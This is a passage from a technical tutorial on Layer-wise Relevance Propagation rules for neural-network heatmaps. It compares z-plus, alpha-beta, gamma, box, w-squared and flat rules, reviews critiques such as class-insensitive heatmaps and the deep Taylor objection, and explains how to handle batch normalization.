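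Montavon and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two non-negative numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute the positive parts of x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. LRP-0 assigns the whole output of 1.1 to the first number at the input (1.1, 1) and to the second at (1, 1.1). The z-plus rule gives (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), so the explanation shifts only slightly between these nearly identical inputs.

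In this example, the z-plus scores equal the Shapley values, which come from game theory and average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the first number in (1.1, 1) is added first, it raises the output by 1.1, and if it is added second, it raises the output by 0.1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. This agreement is not guaranteed in a deep network, but Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) report in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, makes explanations more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values in practice.

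Measurements on VGG-16 agree with this account. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules using a tiny perturbation that switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changed which value was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The z-plus map changed least, the map for alpha 2 and beta 1 changed only slightly more, and the LRP-0 map changed by far the most.

They also tested faithfulness on 200 photographs by blurring patches of 16 by 16 pixels, once starting with the most relevant patch and once with the least relevant, and measuring the gap between the two class-score curves. The gap was 0.431 for both z-plus and the alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1, 0.053 for LRP-0, and about zero for a random map. The test puts LRP-0 at a disadvantage because its positive and negative scores largely cancel within each patch. The result shows that the LRP-0 map is of little use for finding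 important regions, which is what most users want from a heatmap, but it is weaker evidence about individual pixels.

The positive rules also assign less relevance to the biases. Under z-plus, a bias of 0.5 in the example neuron counts as another positive contribution and receives 0.5 out of 4.5, or 11% of the relevance, instead of half. Across the whole of VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the biases absorbed 92% of the logit under LRP-0, 32% under alpha 2, beta 1 and 16% under z-plus. Many programs avoid the issue by setting the biases to zero in the backward pass.

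### How large the scores can become

The limits above concern one neuron. Binder and colleagues derive limits for a whole network by treating each layer as a matrix of shares and multiplying the matrices. They set the relevance at the output to 1. For a network with n layers, the range between the highest and the lowest value that a heatmap can contain is then at most

- 1, if β = 0
- 2^(n−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(n−1), if β > 0.

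Under z-plus, all shares are non-negative and add up to one, so no pixel can receive more than the total relevance. When β is positive, relevance can have either sign, and a negative share of negative relevance is positive, so positive and negative relevance can increase each other from layer to layer. The limits for z-plus and alpha-beta don't depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding limit for the gradient is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices.

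For 16 layers and β = 1, the formula gives 2^15 × 3 × 2^15, or about 3.2 billion. This is a worst case, approached only if shares of the same sign meet at the same neurons in every layer, without any cancellation. Gibaru and Nyiri give a tighter limit, in which total absolute relevance grows by a factor of at most α + β per layer. For the same network, that limit is 3^16, or about 43 million, times the output.

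Real heatmaps stay far below both figures. On VGG-16, an average of 20% of the relevance in the alpha 2, beta 1 maps was negative. Together with the 32% of the logit that went to the biases, this implies that the absolute pixel scores add up to about 1.1 times the logit. The highest amplification that Gibaru and Nyiri report for this rule is a median factor of 21, on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

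The growth of the limit with depth nevertheless fits an early observation by Montavon and colleagues (2017), who wrote that alpha 2, beta 1 worked well on CaffeNet but that alpha 1, beta 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. CaffeNet has 8 layers with weights and GoogleNet has 22. With β = 1, the limit of Binder and colleagues is about 49,000 for 8 layers and 13 trillion for 22, whereas with β = 0 it is 1 for both. The two networks also differ in many other ways, so the match is suggestive at most. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) had recommended alpha 2, beta 1 for a wide range of networks because it gave sharp heatmaps and could show evidence against a class. Montavon and colleagues (2017) advised starting with z-plus in the hidden layers and changing to alpha 2, beta 1 if the heatmap was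 too diffuse or the user needed negative relevance.

For the gamma rule, Binder and colleagues also assume that, at every neuron with any positive contributions, the negative total N is smaller than √γ times the positive total P. With γ = 100, N must be less than ten times P, and their formula limits the range over 16 layers to about 190,000. This limit is loose, because as γ goes to infinity it approaches 32,768, while the rule itself approaches z-plus, whose range is at most 1.

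An active ReLU neuron without a positive bias always meets this condition if γ is above 1. Other neurons may not, and tests by Binder and colleagues suggest that this matters. They averaged heatmaps over noisy copies of an image and measured how far apart two such averages were. On EfficientNet-V2-S, the distance for gradient × input was 6.5 times that for z-plus, 6.4 times that for γ = 100 and 2.6 times that for alpha 2, beta 1. On Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer image classifier, the distance for gradient × input was again 6.5 times that for z-plus, but γ = 100 did worse than gradient × input. Binder and colleagues did not check whether their condition held in these tests, but they saw outliers suggesting that a γ of 100 was often too small.

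The advantage of alpha 2, beta 1 also depended on the kind of alteration. When Binder and colleagues varied colour and brightness instead of adding noise, the averages for alpha 2, beta 1 on EfficientNet-V2-S were slightly farther apart than those for gradient × input.

### Why the rules suit convolutional layers with ReLUs

After a ReLU, the positive contributions are exactly those with positive weights, which makes z-plus easy to compute. Montavon and colleagues describe a procedure that uses a copy of the layer with its negative weights and its biases set to zero:

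1. Send the layer's input activations forward through the copy, which gives the denominator for each neuron.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by its denominator.
3. Send the results backwards through the copy, as in an ordinary gradient calculation.
4. Multiply the result for each input by its activation.

For the gamma rule, the software uses a copy of the layer in which each positive weight is multiplied by 1 + γ. It can run this copy with the fast forward and backward operations for convolutions that neural network libraries already contain, so it needs no special code for each type of layer.

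The ReLU also gives a reason to favour positive contributions. A neuron without a positive bias becomes active only when its positive contributions outweigh the negative ones. The positive contributions account for the activation, and the negative ones only reduce it. Whenever such a neuron has relevance to pass on, it therefore has at least one input with a positive contribution to receive it. A Taylor expansion leads to the same rule if the biases are zero or negative.

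The small patches of a convolutional layer also limit how far z-plus can spread relevance. Montavon and colleagues observed that LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in dense layers, and they advised using networks with few dense layers.

### When activations can be negative

When activations can be negative, a contribution may not have the same sign as its weight. Some papers define the rules by the sign of the contribution, as the formulas above do, while others use the sign of the weight. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) and Letzgus and colleagues both write the gamma rule with the modified weight w + γ · max(w, 0). The two versions are identical after a ReLU, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

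Suppose the third input of the example neuron has an activation of −3.5 and a weight of +1. Its contribution is still −3.5, so the version based on contributions gives the same shares as before. But all three weights are now positive, so the version based on weights multiplies every contribution by 1 + γ. This factor cancels, and the result is (6, 2, −7) for any γ, as under LRP-0. A z-plus program that only removes negative weights also returns (6, 2, −7). *Hidden Monotonicity* contains a harmless case of the same effect, because it rewrites a network so that no weight is negative and then sets γ to 0.

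Even the version based on contributions loses some of its guarantees in the many newer networks that replace the ReLU with the GELU, a smooth function that lets small negative values through. A neuron with a negative sum can then carry relevance, and the gamma denominator (1 + γ)P − N can be close to zero. Under z-plus, a neuron whose contributions are all negative has no input to pass its relevance to. Gibaru and Nyiri found that z-plus lost a median of 45% of the output this way on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses GELUs. The loss occurred at points where the network adds two signals and both are negative.

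They fixed the loss by dividing the relevance of such neurons among the negative contributions. The repaired rule scored 0.216 on the blurring test, the same as LRP-0. On VGG-16, z-plus had scored eight times as high as LRP-0, so the benefit of ignoring negative contributions may not carry over to networks without ReLUs. A variant in which α grows with each neuron's activation gave the best result on ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.249.

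### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the class

The most serious objection to z-plus is that using it in every layer yields nearly the same heatmap for every class. Sixt and colleagues explain that passing relevance down through a layer multiplies it by that layer's matrix of shares, which has no negative entries under z-plus. Each multiplication blends the relevance of different neurons, so different starting points become more alike. For example, in a network with two neurons per layer, each neuron might pass 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the left, and another with all of it on the right. One layer down, the left neuron holds 60% for the first class and 40% for the second. After three layers, it holds 50.4% and 49.6%. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices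 approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting point into the same pattern, differing only in overall size. The final layer, which separates the classes, then has almost no influence on where the relevance goes.

Several experiments support the objection. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reported that LRP heatmaps for AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet differed from image to image but showed the same foreground objects for every class. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance near the output with two different sets of random numbers and propagated each back towards the input. Even in a network with only six layers, the two z-plus results pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri ranked pixels by absolute relevance in the heatmaps for the two highest-scoring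 classes. The rank correlation between the two heatmaps was 1.00 for z-plus and 0.76 for LRP-0.

Adding some negative relevance does not solve the problem. The rank correlation for α = 2 and β = 1 was also 1.00, and this setting also converged in tests by Sixt and colleagues. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Sufficiently large values prevented convergence but made the heatmaps noisy again, because the blending that removes the noise of LRP-0 also removes the information about the class.

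Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a different mechanism. A ReLU neuron becomes active when its weight vector points roughly the same way as its input. A rule that discards negative terms in effect adds up the weight vectors of active neurons, and the sum resembles the input. They prove that in a network with one very wide hidden layer and random weights, the map approximates the image itself. In their view, such heatmaps show which input information the network uses and are not scores for each pixel. This may explain why the maps look clear, but it does not answer the objection, because a map that resembles the image can also look the same for every class.

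The same doubt applies to the independence from weight size. Binder and colleagues regard it as a form of robustness and use it to explain why LRP heatmaps change little when researchers randomize a network's upper layers. Sixt and colleagues take that lack of change as evidence that the heatmap does not explain the decision.

The usual reply is to keep LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the dense layers near the output and use the positive rules only in the convolutional layers. The relevance that reaches the top convolutional layer then already differs between classes, and it can't spread far below that because each convolutional filter covers only a small patch. Sixt and colleagues tested this arrangement with LRP-0 in the dense layers and either alpha 1, beta 0 or alpha 2, beta 1 below them. On VGG-16, randomizing the upper layers did change the heatmaps, but mostly by making coarse regions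 brighter or darker. The dense layers could not bring out different details within a region. Such a heatmap can highlight the cat rather than the dog when they are in different parts of a photograph, but it is a poor guide to which features of a single dog distinguish one breed from another.

The reply fails more completely on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer. Below that layer, an averaging step treats all positions alike. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few overlapping 3 by 3 patches cover most of the image. Sixt and colleagues found that the heatmaps still converged across the whole image.

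The gamma rule was not among the methods they tested. The theorem does not apply to it directly because its share matrices contain negative entries, but the same is true of alpha 2, beta 1, which converged anyway. A small γ stays close to LRP-0 and should preserve more of the difference between classes, while a large γ behaves like z-plus. The choice of γ is therefore a trade-off between noise and class sensitivity, and it also affects how much relevance falls on the object.

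## Rules for the input layer: box, w-squared and flat

The rules for hidden layers treat a zero as the absence of a signal. This makes sense after a ReLU, where zero means that a neuron is inactive. At the input, zero may mean black, white or an average colour, depending on the preprocessing. Practitioners therefore often use a separate rule for the first layer. The box and w-squared rules are derived by considering which input values are possible. The flat rule gives up detail to make the heatmap easier to read.

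### Why the hidden-layer rules fail at the pixels

A neuron with weights 1 and −1 and no bias can detect an edge by comparing two neighbouring pixels, whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the first pixel is white and the second is black, their contributions are 1 and 0, and the neuron's output is 1. LRP-0 assigns all the relevance to the white pixel. The epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules also give the black pixel none, because each pixel's share has the pixel's value as a factor. But the black pixel matters just as much as the white one, because the output would fall to zero if it turned white.

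Now suppose that the same picture is encoded with black as −1 and white as 0. The neuron's output is still 1, but the white pixel now contributes 0 and the black pixel contributes 1, so all the relevance moves to the black pixel.

The two weights of this neuron add up to zero, so the shift does not affect its sum. For other neurons, a change in the bias can cancel the effect of the shift. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues used this to build two equivalent networks in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then adapted it to values from −1 to 0 by changing only the biases of the first layer. Both versions classified 98.3% of the digits correctly and had identical gradients, but gradient × input and the basic form of LRP produced different heatmaps for the two.

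In another test, Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again corrected the biases, so the network's output did not depend on the pattern. The checkerboard still appeared in the heatmaps. These methods lack a property that Kindermans and colleagues call "input invariance".

Most classifiers for photographs use a third encoding, which subtracts an average from each colour value and divides the result by a standard deviation. Black then becomes negative and a medium grey becomes zero, so LRP-0 gives a pixel of that grey no relevance.

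### Three rules from one Taylor expansion

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived rules for different kinds of input from a single argument. They explain a neuron's activation by comparing the actual input with a nearby input at which the activation is zero, which they call a root point. Write x_i for the value of input i. The derivation has four steps:

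1. Treat the relevance of neuron j as its activation times a positive constant c_j. While the neuron is active, R_j = c_j (Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j).
2. Starting from the actual input, move along a straight line with direction v until the neuron's sum reaches zero. The inputs at this root point are x̃_i.
3. The sum changes linearly along the way, so R_j = c_j Σ_i w_ij (x_i − x̃_i). Each term of this sum is the share of one input.
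4. The differences x_i − x̃_i are proportional to v_i, so input i receives the fraction v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj of the neuron's relevance.

In the general LRP formula, this means q_ij = v_i w_ij. The constant c_j cancels, so the rule depends only on the direction of the search. Searching straight towards the origin, with v_i = x_i, gives LRP-0.

If the inputs can be any real numbers, the shortest way to a root point runs along the neuron's own weights, so v_i = w_ij. This gives the w-squared rule:

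R_i = Σ_j ( w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj² ) R_j.

If the inputs can't be negative, as after a ReLU, the nearest root point may still have negative values. Montavon, Bach and colleagues instead keep the inputs with negative weights fixed and shrink the others towards zero. The search direction is then v_i = x_i for positive weights and 0 for negative ones, which gives the z-plus rule.

Pixels have a lower limit l_i and an upper limit h_i. Here, the search lowers the inputs with positive weights towards l_i and raises those with negative weights towards h_i. Let w⁺_ij be the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let w⁻_ij be the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The result is the box rule:

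R_i = Σ_j ( q_ij / Σ_k q_kj ) R_j, with q_ij = x_i w_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij.

The table applies the three rules to the example neuron, which has inputs (1.5, 1, 3.5), weights (2, 1, −1) and a weighted sum of 0.5.

| Rule | Possible inputs | Root point | Shares of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | any real number | (1.33, 0.92, 3.58) | (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) |
| z-plus | zero or more | (1.31, 0.88, 3.5) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
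| box | from 0 to 4 | (1.33, 0.89, 3.56) | (0.67, 0.22, 0.11) |

The w-squared shares are the squared weights 4, 1 and 1 divided by 6. For the box rule, the values of q are 3, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 4.5. This total is the difference between the neuron's actual sum, 0.5, and the lowest sum possible within the limits, −4, which occurs at the input (0, 0, 4). Each q is one input's contribution to that difference. The third input receives relevance because it is 3.5 rather than 4 and so inhibits the neuron less than it could.

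The derivation requires zero or negative biases and limits with l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i. The neuron is then always inactive at the far end of the search, so a root point exists along the way. Montavon, Bach and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the w-squared and box rules conserve relevance and never turn positive relevance negative. Large image classifiers also contain positive biases, so for these networks Montavon, Bach and colleagues add each positive bias to the denominator.

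### What the box rule changes

The formula for q_ij can also be written as (x_i − l_i) w⁺_ij + (x_i − h_i) w⁻_ij. Only the distances from the limits matter, so the shares stay the same when the pixels and the limits shift together. For the edge detector, the box rule gives half of the relevance to each pixel in both encodings. The w-squared and flat rules are also unaffected by a shift because they do not use pixel values. All three rules avoid the failure that Kindermans and colleagues found, provided the software leaves the bias out of the denominator. If it includes positive biases, the correction for the shift changes the shares. The box rule would also need separate limits for each pixel to remain unaffected by the checkerboard.

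The box rule can assign relevance to both sides of an edge in an image, to the bright side through positive weights and to the dark side through negative ones. Montavon, Bach and colleagues used this rule in the first layer and z-plus in all the others to explain a network's predictions on photographs. In a picture of a volcano, the relevance lay on both sides of the mountain's outline, which is consistent with a network needing both sides to detect an edge.

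The box rule can also assign relevance to empty areas. In his tutorial, Montavon applies it to handwritten digits, with limits of −1 for black and +1 for white. The heatmap for a "3" includes two horizontal bars in the black background beside the digit, where white pixels would make it look like an "8". Similarly, a black area above a "4" supports "4" over "9".

The direct comparison between the box and w-squared rules relies on visual inspection of heatmaps. Montavon, Bach and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Both rules placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. Both also produced blurred maps, but the box maps covered the whole digit and were well aligned with it, while the w-squared maps did not line up exactly with the strokes. The misalignment arises because, under w-squared, a hidden neuron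 divides its relevance among the pixels in the same proportions whatever the image contains. The image affects the heatmap only through the amount of relevance that each hidden neuron holds.

In the supplement to their paper, Montavon, Bach and colleagues compared their method, which includes the box rule, with the older alpha-beta and epsilon rules, each applied in every layer down to the pixels. The older rules gave sharper heatmaps and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, but their best settings differed between networks, and some settings produced negative relevance in the black areas of the digit images.

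The older rules also showed less of the grid pattern caused by the first layer's stride, which is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. CaffeNet's first filters cover 11 by 11 pixels and move four pixels at a time, so some pixels lie under four filter positions and others under nine. A rule that gives every pixel in the patch a share of the relevance makes this uneven coverage visible. Montavon and colleagues, in their 2017 tutorial, recommend averaging the heatmaps of several slightly shifted copies of the image to reduce such patterns. VGG-16 does not have this problem because its filters move one pixel at a time.

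### Setting the limits

The limits must be on the same scale as the values that enter the network. If colour values run from 0 to 1 before normalization, the limits afterwards are

l = (0 − mean) / standard deviation, and h = (1 − mean) / standard deviation.

Montavon's code for VGG-16 uses the standard means and standard deviations for ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which the network was trained. For red, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation 0.229, so the limits are −2.12 and 2.25. For green they are −2.04 and 2.43, and for blue −1.80 and 2.64. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* obtains the limits more safely by sending an all-black and an all-white image through the same normalization as the photograph. This also works for preprocessing steps that treat each position differently, such as subtracting an average image.

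Limits that are too narrow bring back negative shares. With an upper limit of 3 instead of 4, the third input of the example neuron lies outside the range, and the shares become (0.86, 0.29, −0.14). A common mistake is to leave the limits at 0 and 1 after normalization. Black pixels then lie far below the lower limit, and positive and negative terms can nearly cancel in the denominator, as they do under LRP-0.

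Limits that are too wide cause less obvious damage. With limits of −100 and 100, the example neuron's shares are (0.51, 0.25, 0.24), almost exactly proportional to the absolute weights. The pixel values then have almost no influence on the shares, so the box rule loses its main advantage over w-squared.

### The flat rule

The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, so q_ij = 1 for every connection. In the example neuron, each input receives a third of the relevance. The rule is meant to control how coarse the heatmap is, and it is not derived from an assumption about the range of the inputs.

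The idea came from an older type of image classifier, which first summarizes small patches of an image as lists of numbers called local descriptors. It is often unclear how a single pixel influences a descriptor, so researchers spread each descriptor's relevance evenly over its patch. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) chose to apply the same procedure to neural networks. Below a cut-off point in the network, they ignore the weights and activations and distribute relevance using only the area of the image that each neuron covers.

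They compared fine and coarse heatmaps for photographs from 20 classes. In their view, a fine map shows which local cues the classifier has learned to use, such as hard edges, while a coarse map shows which region it concentrates on. They suggest that a doctor could use a coarse map to locate suspicious tissue in a large microscope image and then a fine map to check the classifier's reasons. In one of their examples, an older classifier chose "chair", and the finer map showed that the classifier relied mainly on the structure of the chair itself, which was hard to see in the coarse map.

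The flat rule ignores what the filters in its layer have learned. Suppose two neurons cover the same patch, one detecting a vertical edge and the other the colour red. The rule spreads their relevance in the same way, giving equal amounts to each pixel's red, green and blue values. The pixel heatmap is therefore a blurred copy of the relevance map one layer up, with no detail smaller than a filter patch and no information about which colour mattered.

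Using the flat rule in more layers increases the blur. In VGG-16, whose filters measure 3 by 3, a flat first layer spreads each neuron's relevance over 3 by 3 pixels. Two flat layers spread it over 5 by 5 pixels, with the most relevance in the centre. Four flat layers spread it over up to 14 by 14 pixels, because a pooling layer in between doubles the spacing between neurons. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which tested explanations of networks for geoscience, describes choosing which layers are flat as the user's way to set the resolution. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), users normally apply the rule only to the first layer.

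Equal resolution can matter when researchers compare heatmaps from different networks. In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) studied four networks that estimate age and gender from photographs of faces. The filters in the lower layers ranged in width from 2 to 11 pixels, so the raw heatmaps would have differed in resolution even if the networks had relied on the same facial features. They used the flat rule in some of the lower layers to make the heatmaps comparable, but such a comparison can't reveal fine differences between the networks.

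In a dense layer, the flat rule erases information about position. In Montavon's digit network, which has 784 pixels and a dense first layer, each pixel would receive 1/784 of the total relevance for every image and every class. Bach and colleagues suggest w-squared for such layers because it at least keeps the differences between weights. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* lists both dense and convolutional layers as suitable for its flat rule, so users have to avoid this mistake themselves.

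A flat heatmap may look more convincing than a detailed one only because it is smoother. Localization tests have measured whether adding the flat rule also changes how much relevance falls on the object. In Zennit, a user can replace the box rule with the flat rule in the first layer and leave the other layers unchanged. A pattern that appears only under the box rule comes from the last step of the propagation, and the relevance above that step contains no separate evidence for it.

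### Which rule fits which input

The box rule is the natural choice for pixels if the user wants detail, because the limits of pixel values are known exactly. Researchers have also used it to explain networks that answer questions about images. The flat rule suits users who only want to know which region matters. The w-squared rule has few advantages for photographs, since it neither uses the pixel values nor produces a controlled amount of blur. However, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists both w-squared and flat for the bottom layers of networks that play Atari video games.

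Standardized measurements, such as a patient's blood pressure minus the average and divided by the standard deviation, have no fixed limits. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend w-squared for real-valued inputs. But its relevance scores don't reflect whether a patient's blood pressure was unusual, because each hidden neuron divides its relevance among the inputs in the same proportions for every patient. LRP-0 or the epsilon rule may be more useful. Zero causes problems as a reference for pixels, but here it stands for the average patient, so these rules give an average value no relevance and attribute the prediction to values that differ from the average.

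The w-squared rule also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the first input of the example neuron is a length, and it is recorded in a unit ten times smaller. Its value rises from 1.5 to 15, and reducing its weight from 2 to 0.2 keeps the neuron's output the same. But the input's share under w-squared falls from 67% to 2%. The rule therefore makes sense only if all inputs are on a common scale, as they are after standardization. The change of unit does not affect LRP-0, or the box rule if its limits are converted too.

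The box rule can be applied to standardized data by setting artificial limits. An example in Zennit's documentation sets them at three standard deviations on either side of zero for random data. Real measurements sometimes lie outside such a range and can then receive shares of relevance with the wrong sign, so the smallest and largest values in the dataset are safer limits.

One-hot inputs represent a category as a list of zeros with a single 1. For example, a letter of DNA can be coded with one position each for A, C, G and T. Judging from the formulas, LRP-0, the epsilon rule and z-plus are better suited to such data, because they give relevance only to the position with the 1. Suppose the four weights are (1, −1, −1, −1) and the letter is A. LRP-0 gives all the relevance to A. The box rule with limits 0 and 1 gives a quarter to each position, which credits the absence of C, G and T separately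 even though it follows from the presence of A. These limits also allow several positions to be 1 at once, which is impossible. A user who only needs the relevance of the whole letter can avoid the problem by adding up the four scores.

Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a text model, have no natural limits either. A neuron in a convolutional text model receives several neighbouring words. Under w-squared or flat, it would divide relevance among these words by position alone, so "terrible" would receive the same share as "the" in the same place. The epsilon rule, which practitioners commonly use for text, avoids this. It also fits the usual test, in which researchers remove a word by setting its embedding to zero. Kindermans and colleagues report that earlier work considered a list of zeros a reasonable reference for text, but warn that the effects of this choice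 are harder to see in text than in images.

### The objection to the Taylor justification

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that deep Taylor decomposition does not give LRP a theoretical foundation, although researchers have often cited it as one.

Part of their criticism is that the range of the inputs does not determine the root point. For the example neuron, with inputs between 0 and 4, the flat rule also corresponds to a permitted root point, (1.42, 0.83, 3.67). Another permitted point, (1.5, 1, 4), would assign all the relevance to the third input, the only one that inhibits the neuron. Choosing the nearest root point does not lead to the box rule either, because the point for w-squared is slightly closer to the actual input and also lies within the limits. Montavon, Bach and colleagues search along one particular line because finding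 the nearest permitted point can be difficult, so the box rule is partly a choice of convenience.

The derivation also treats c_j, the factor that links a neuron's activation to its relevance, as a constant, but in a deep network c_j depends on the layers above. Moving the input to a root point can switch other neurons on or off and so change c_j. Montavon and colleagues argue in their tutorial that c_j is approximately constant because each activation affects it only indirectly. Sixt and Landgraf reply that this can be correct only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input (the surrounding area in which the network's gradient stays the same), which the rules do not ensure.

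They tested the condition on a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points. Under every rule they tried, including w-squared and z-plus, some root points lay in a different linear region. Some also gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. A single counterexample, even from a tiny, untrained network, is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it does not show how far a trained network's heatmaps are from correct ones.

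Sixt and Landgraf also consider root points that do satisfy the condition. If these points stay fixed while the input varies within a linear region, the method reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point, which is close to gradient × input. If they move with the input, their movement affects the relevance in the layers below. The theory does not restrict this movement, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory is too unconstrained to support claims that the explanations are reliable.

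The objection is weaker for a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its neurons, because c_j is exactly 1 and the Taylor expansion of each neuron is exact. The choice of root point is still open.

The rules keep their algebraic properties even if they are read as heuristics. The box rule still conserves relevance under the stated conditions, gives weight to dark pixels and is unaffected when pixel values and their limits shift by the same amount. These properties are good reasons to prefer it to LRP-0 at the pixels. However, the theory can no longer be used to claim that the rule's shares are correct, so users must justify the choice by the properties they need and by tests.

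The loss matters more for z-plus than for the input rules. A network may use z-plus in a dozen layers, where it can remove the differences between classes. A rule for the first layer of VGG-16 affects only how relevance is divided within patches of 3 by 3 pixels. It can change the texture of the heatmap and the balance between the two sides of an edge, but it cannot move relevance from one object to another. In a network with a dense first layer, the choice of input rule can change the whole heatmap.

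## Restructuring the network before propagation: batch normalization, residual connections and pooling

The propagation rules work one layer at a time, so the heatmap depends on how the network is divided into layers. A programmer can write the same function as one layer or as two, and LRP may then produce different heatmaps for identical outputs. This is a practical problem because many image classifiers newer than VGG-16 contain batch normalization and residual connections. The usual remedy is canonization, which means rewriting the network in an equivalent form whose layers suit the established rules, then applying LRP.

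### One function, two heatmaps

The example neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, which is 0.5 for the inputs (1.5, 1, 3.5). An equivalent network first computes p = 2x₁ − x₃ and q = x₂, without a ReLU, and then adds p and q. For the same inputs, p is −0.5 and q is 1. The two networks give the same output for every input, but most rules divide one unit of relevance among the three inputs differently in one network than in the other.

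| Rule | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (6, 2, −7) | (6, 2, −7) |
| epsilon 0.5 | (3, 1, −3.5) | (1.5, 0.67, −1.75) |
| gamma 0.25 | (2.5, 0.83, −2.33) | (−10, 1.67, 9.33) |
| z-plus | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

Under the z-plus rule, p receives no relevance because it is negative, so the first input loses the largest share. Under the gamma rule, p receives negative relevance, and the relevance of the first and third inputs changes sign. LRP-0 gives the same shares for both networks because it equals gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Researchers call this property implementation invariance, and the rules that make heatmaps less noisy do not have it.

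Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, show how far relevance can move when a network is restructured without changing its output. They place four photographs in a grid and give each its own copy of the classification layers, so the class score for one photograph cannot depend on the other three. They then insert an extra linear layer before the first classification layer. Most of its neurons copy the original signal, but two sum all the activations from the other three photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two sums cancel in the next layer, so the output stays the same.

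If the photograph itself contributes 2 to a classification neuron, all of it positive, and the activations from the other photographs add up to 98, the neuron receives 2 + 98 − 98. The z-plus rule ignores the −98 and sends 98% of the relevance to photographs that have no influence on the score. On VGG-19, the change moved nearly all the relevance to these photographs. For each unit of relevance at the neuron, LRP-0 would send 49 units through one extra neuron and −49 through the other, and these would cancel as they propagated down.

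Nobody trains a network like this, so the construction shows only what can happen with z-plus, not what usually happens. Merging the two successive linear layers would also remove the problem, because the positive and negative weights would then add up to zero. But merging isn't always possible. A variant could compute the positive sum twice, each time with a ReLU, and give the two copies the weights +1 and −1 in the next layer. The ReLUs would prevent a merge, the output would still be unchanged, and z-plus would still assign 98% of the relevance to the wrong photographs.

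### What batch normalization does to relevance

Batch normalization rescales each channel, which is the output of one filter at all positions. If x is a value in the channel, the layer computes

y = w (x − μ) / s + b.

During training, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over the current batch of images, with a small constant included in s to prevent division by zero. The network learns the scale w and the shift b. When the trained network classifies an image, all four numbers are fixed, so the layer only multiplies x by w/s and adds a constant. A convolution followed by batch normalization is therefore two successive linear layers, as in the example above.

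Suppose the example neuron's sum of 0.5 enters a normalization layer with μ = 1, s = 0.5, w = −1 and b = 0. The layer outputs 1, so the ReLU after it is active. The table shows how the z-plus rule in the convolution divides one unit of relevance under four ways of handling the normalization layer.

| Treatment of normalization | Shares of the three inputs |
|---|---|
| pass relevance through unchanged | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
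| leave the ordinary gradient in place | (−1.5, −0.5, 0) |
| apply LRP-0, counting the constant as a bias | (−0.75, −0.25, 0) |
| merge with the convolution, ignoring biases | (0, 0, 1) |

Because the scale is negative, the neuron is active when its sum is low, and only the third input lowered the sum. Only merging credits that input. Passing relevance through unchanged credits the two inputs that reduced the activation. Leaving the gradient in place multiplies the relevance by w/s, which is −2 here, and breaks conservation. A user can do this by accident in Zennit, which, according to its documentation, leaves the gradient unchanged in any layer without an applicable rule. Its example of a standard composite contains no rule for batch normalization.

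Merging matters less when the batch normalization scale is positive, because it multiplies all of a neuron's contributions by the same positive number, which cancels in LRP-0, z-plus, alpha-beta and gamma. If the software also ignores biases, merging into the preceding convolution gives the same result as passing relevance through the batch normalization layer unchanged. The epsilon rule is an exception because merging changes the size of the sums relative to ε.

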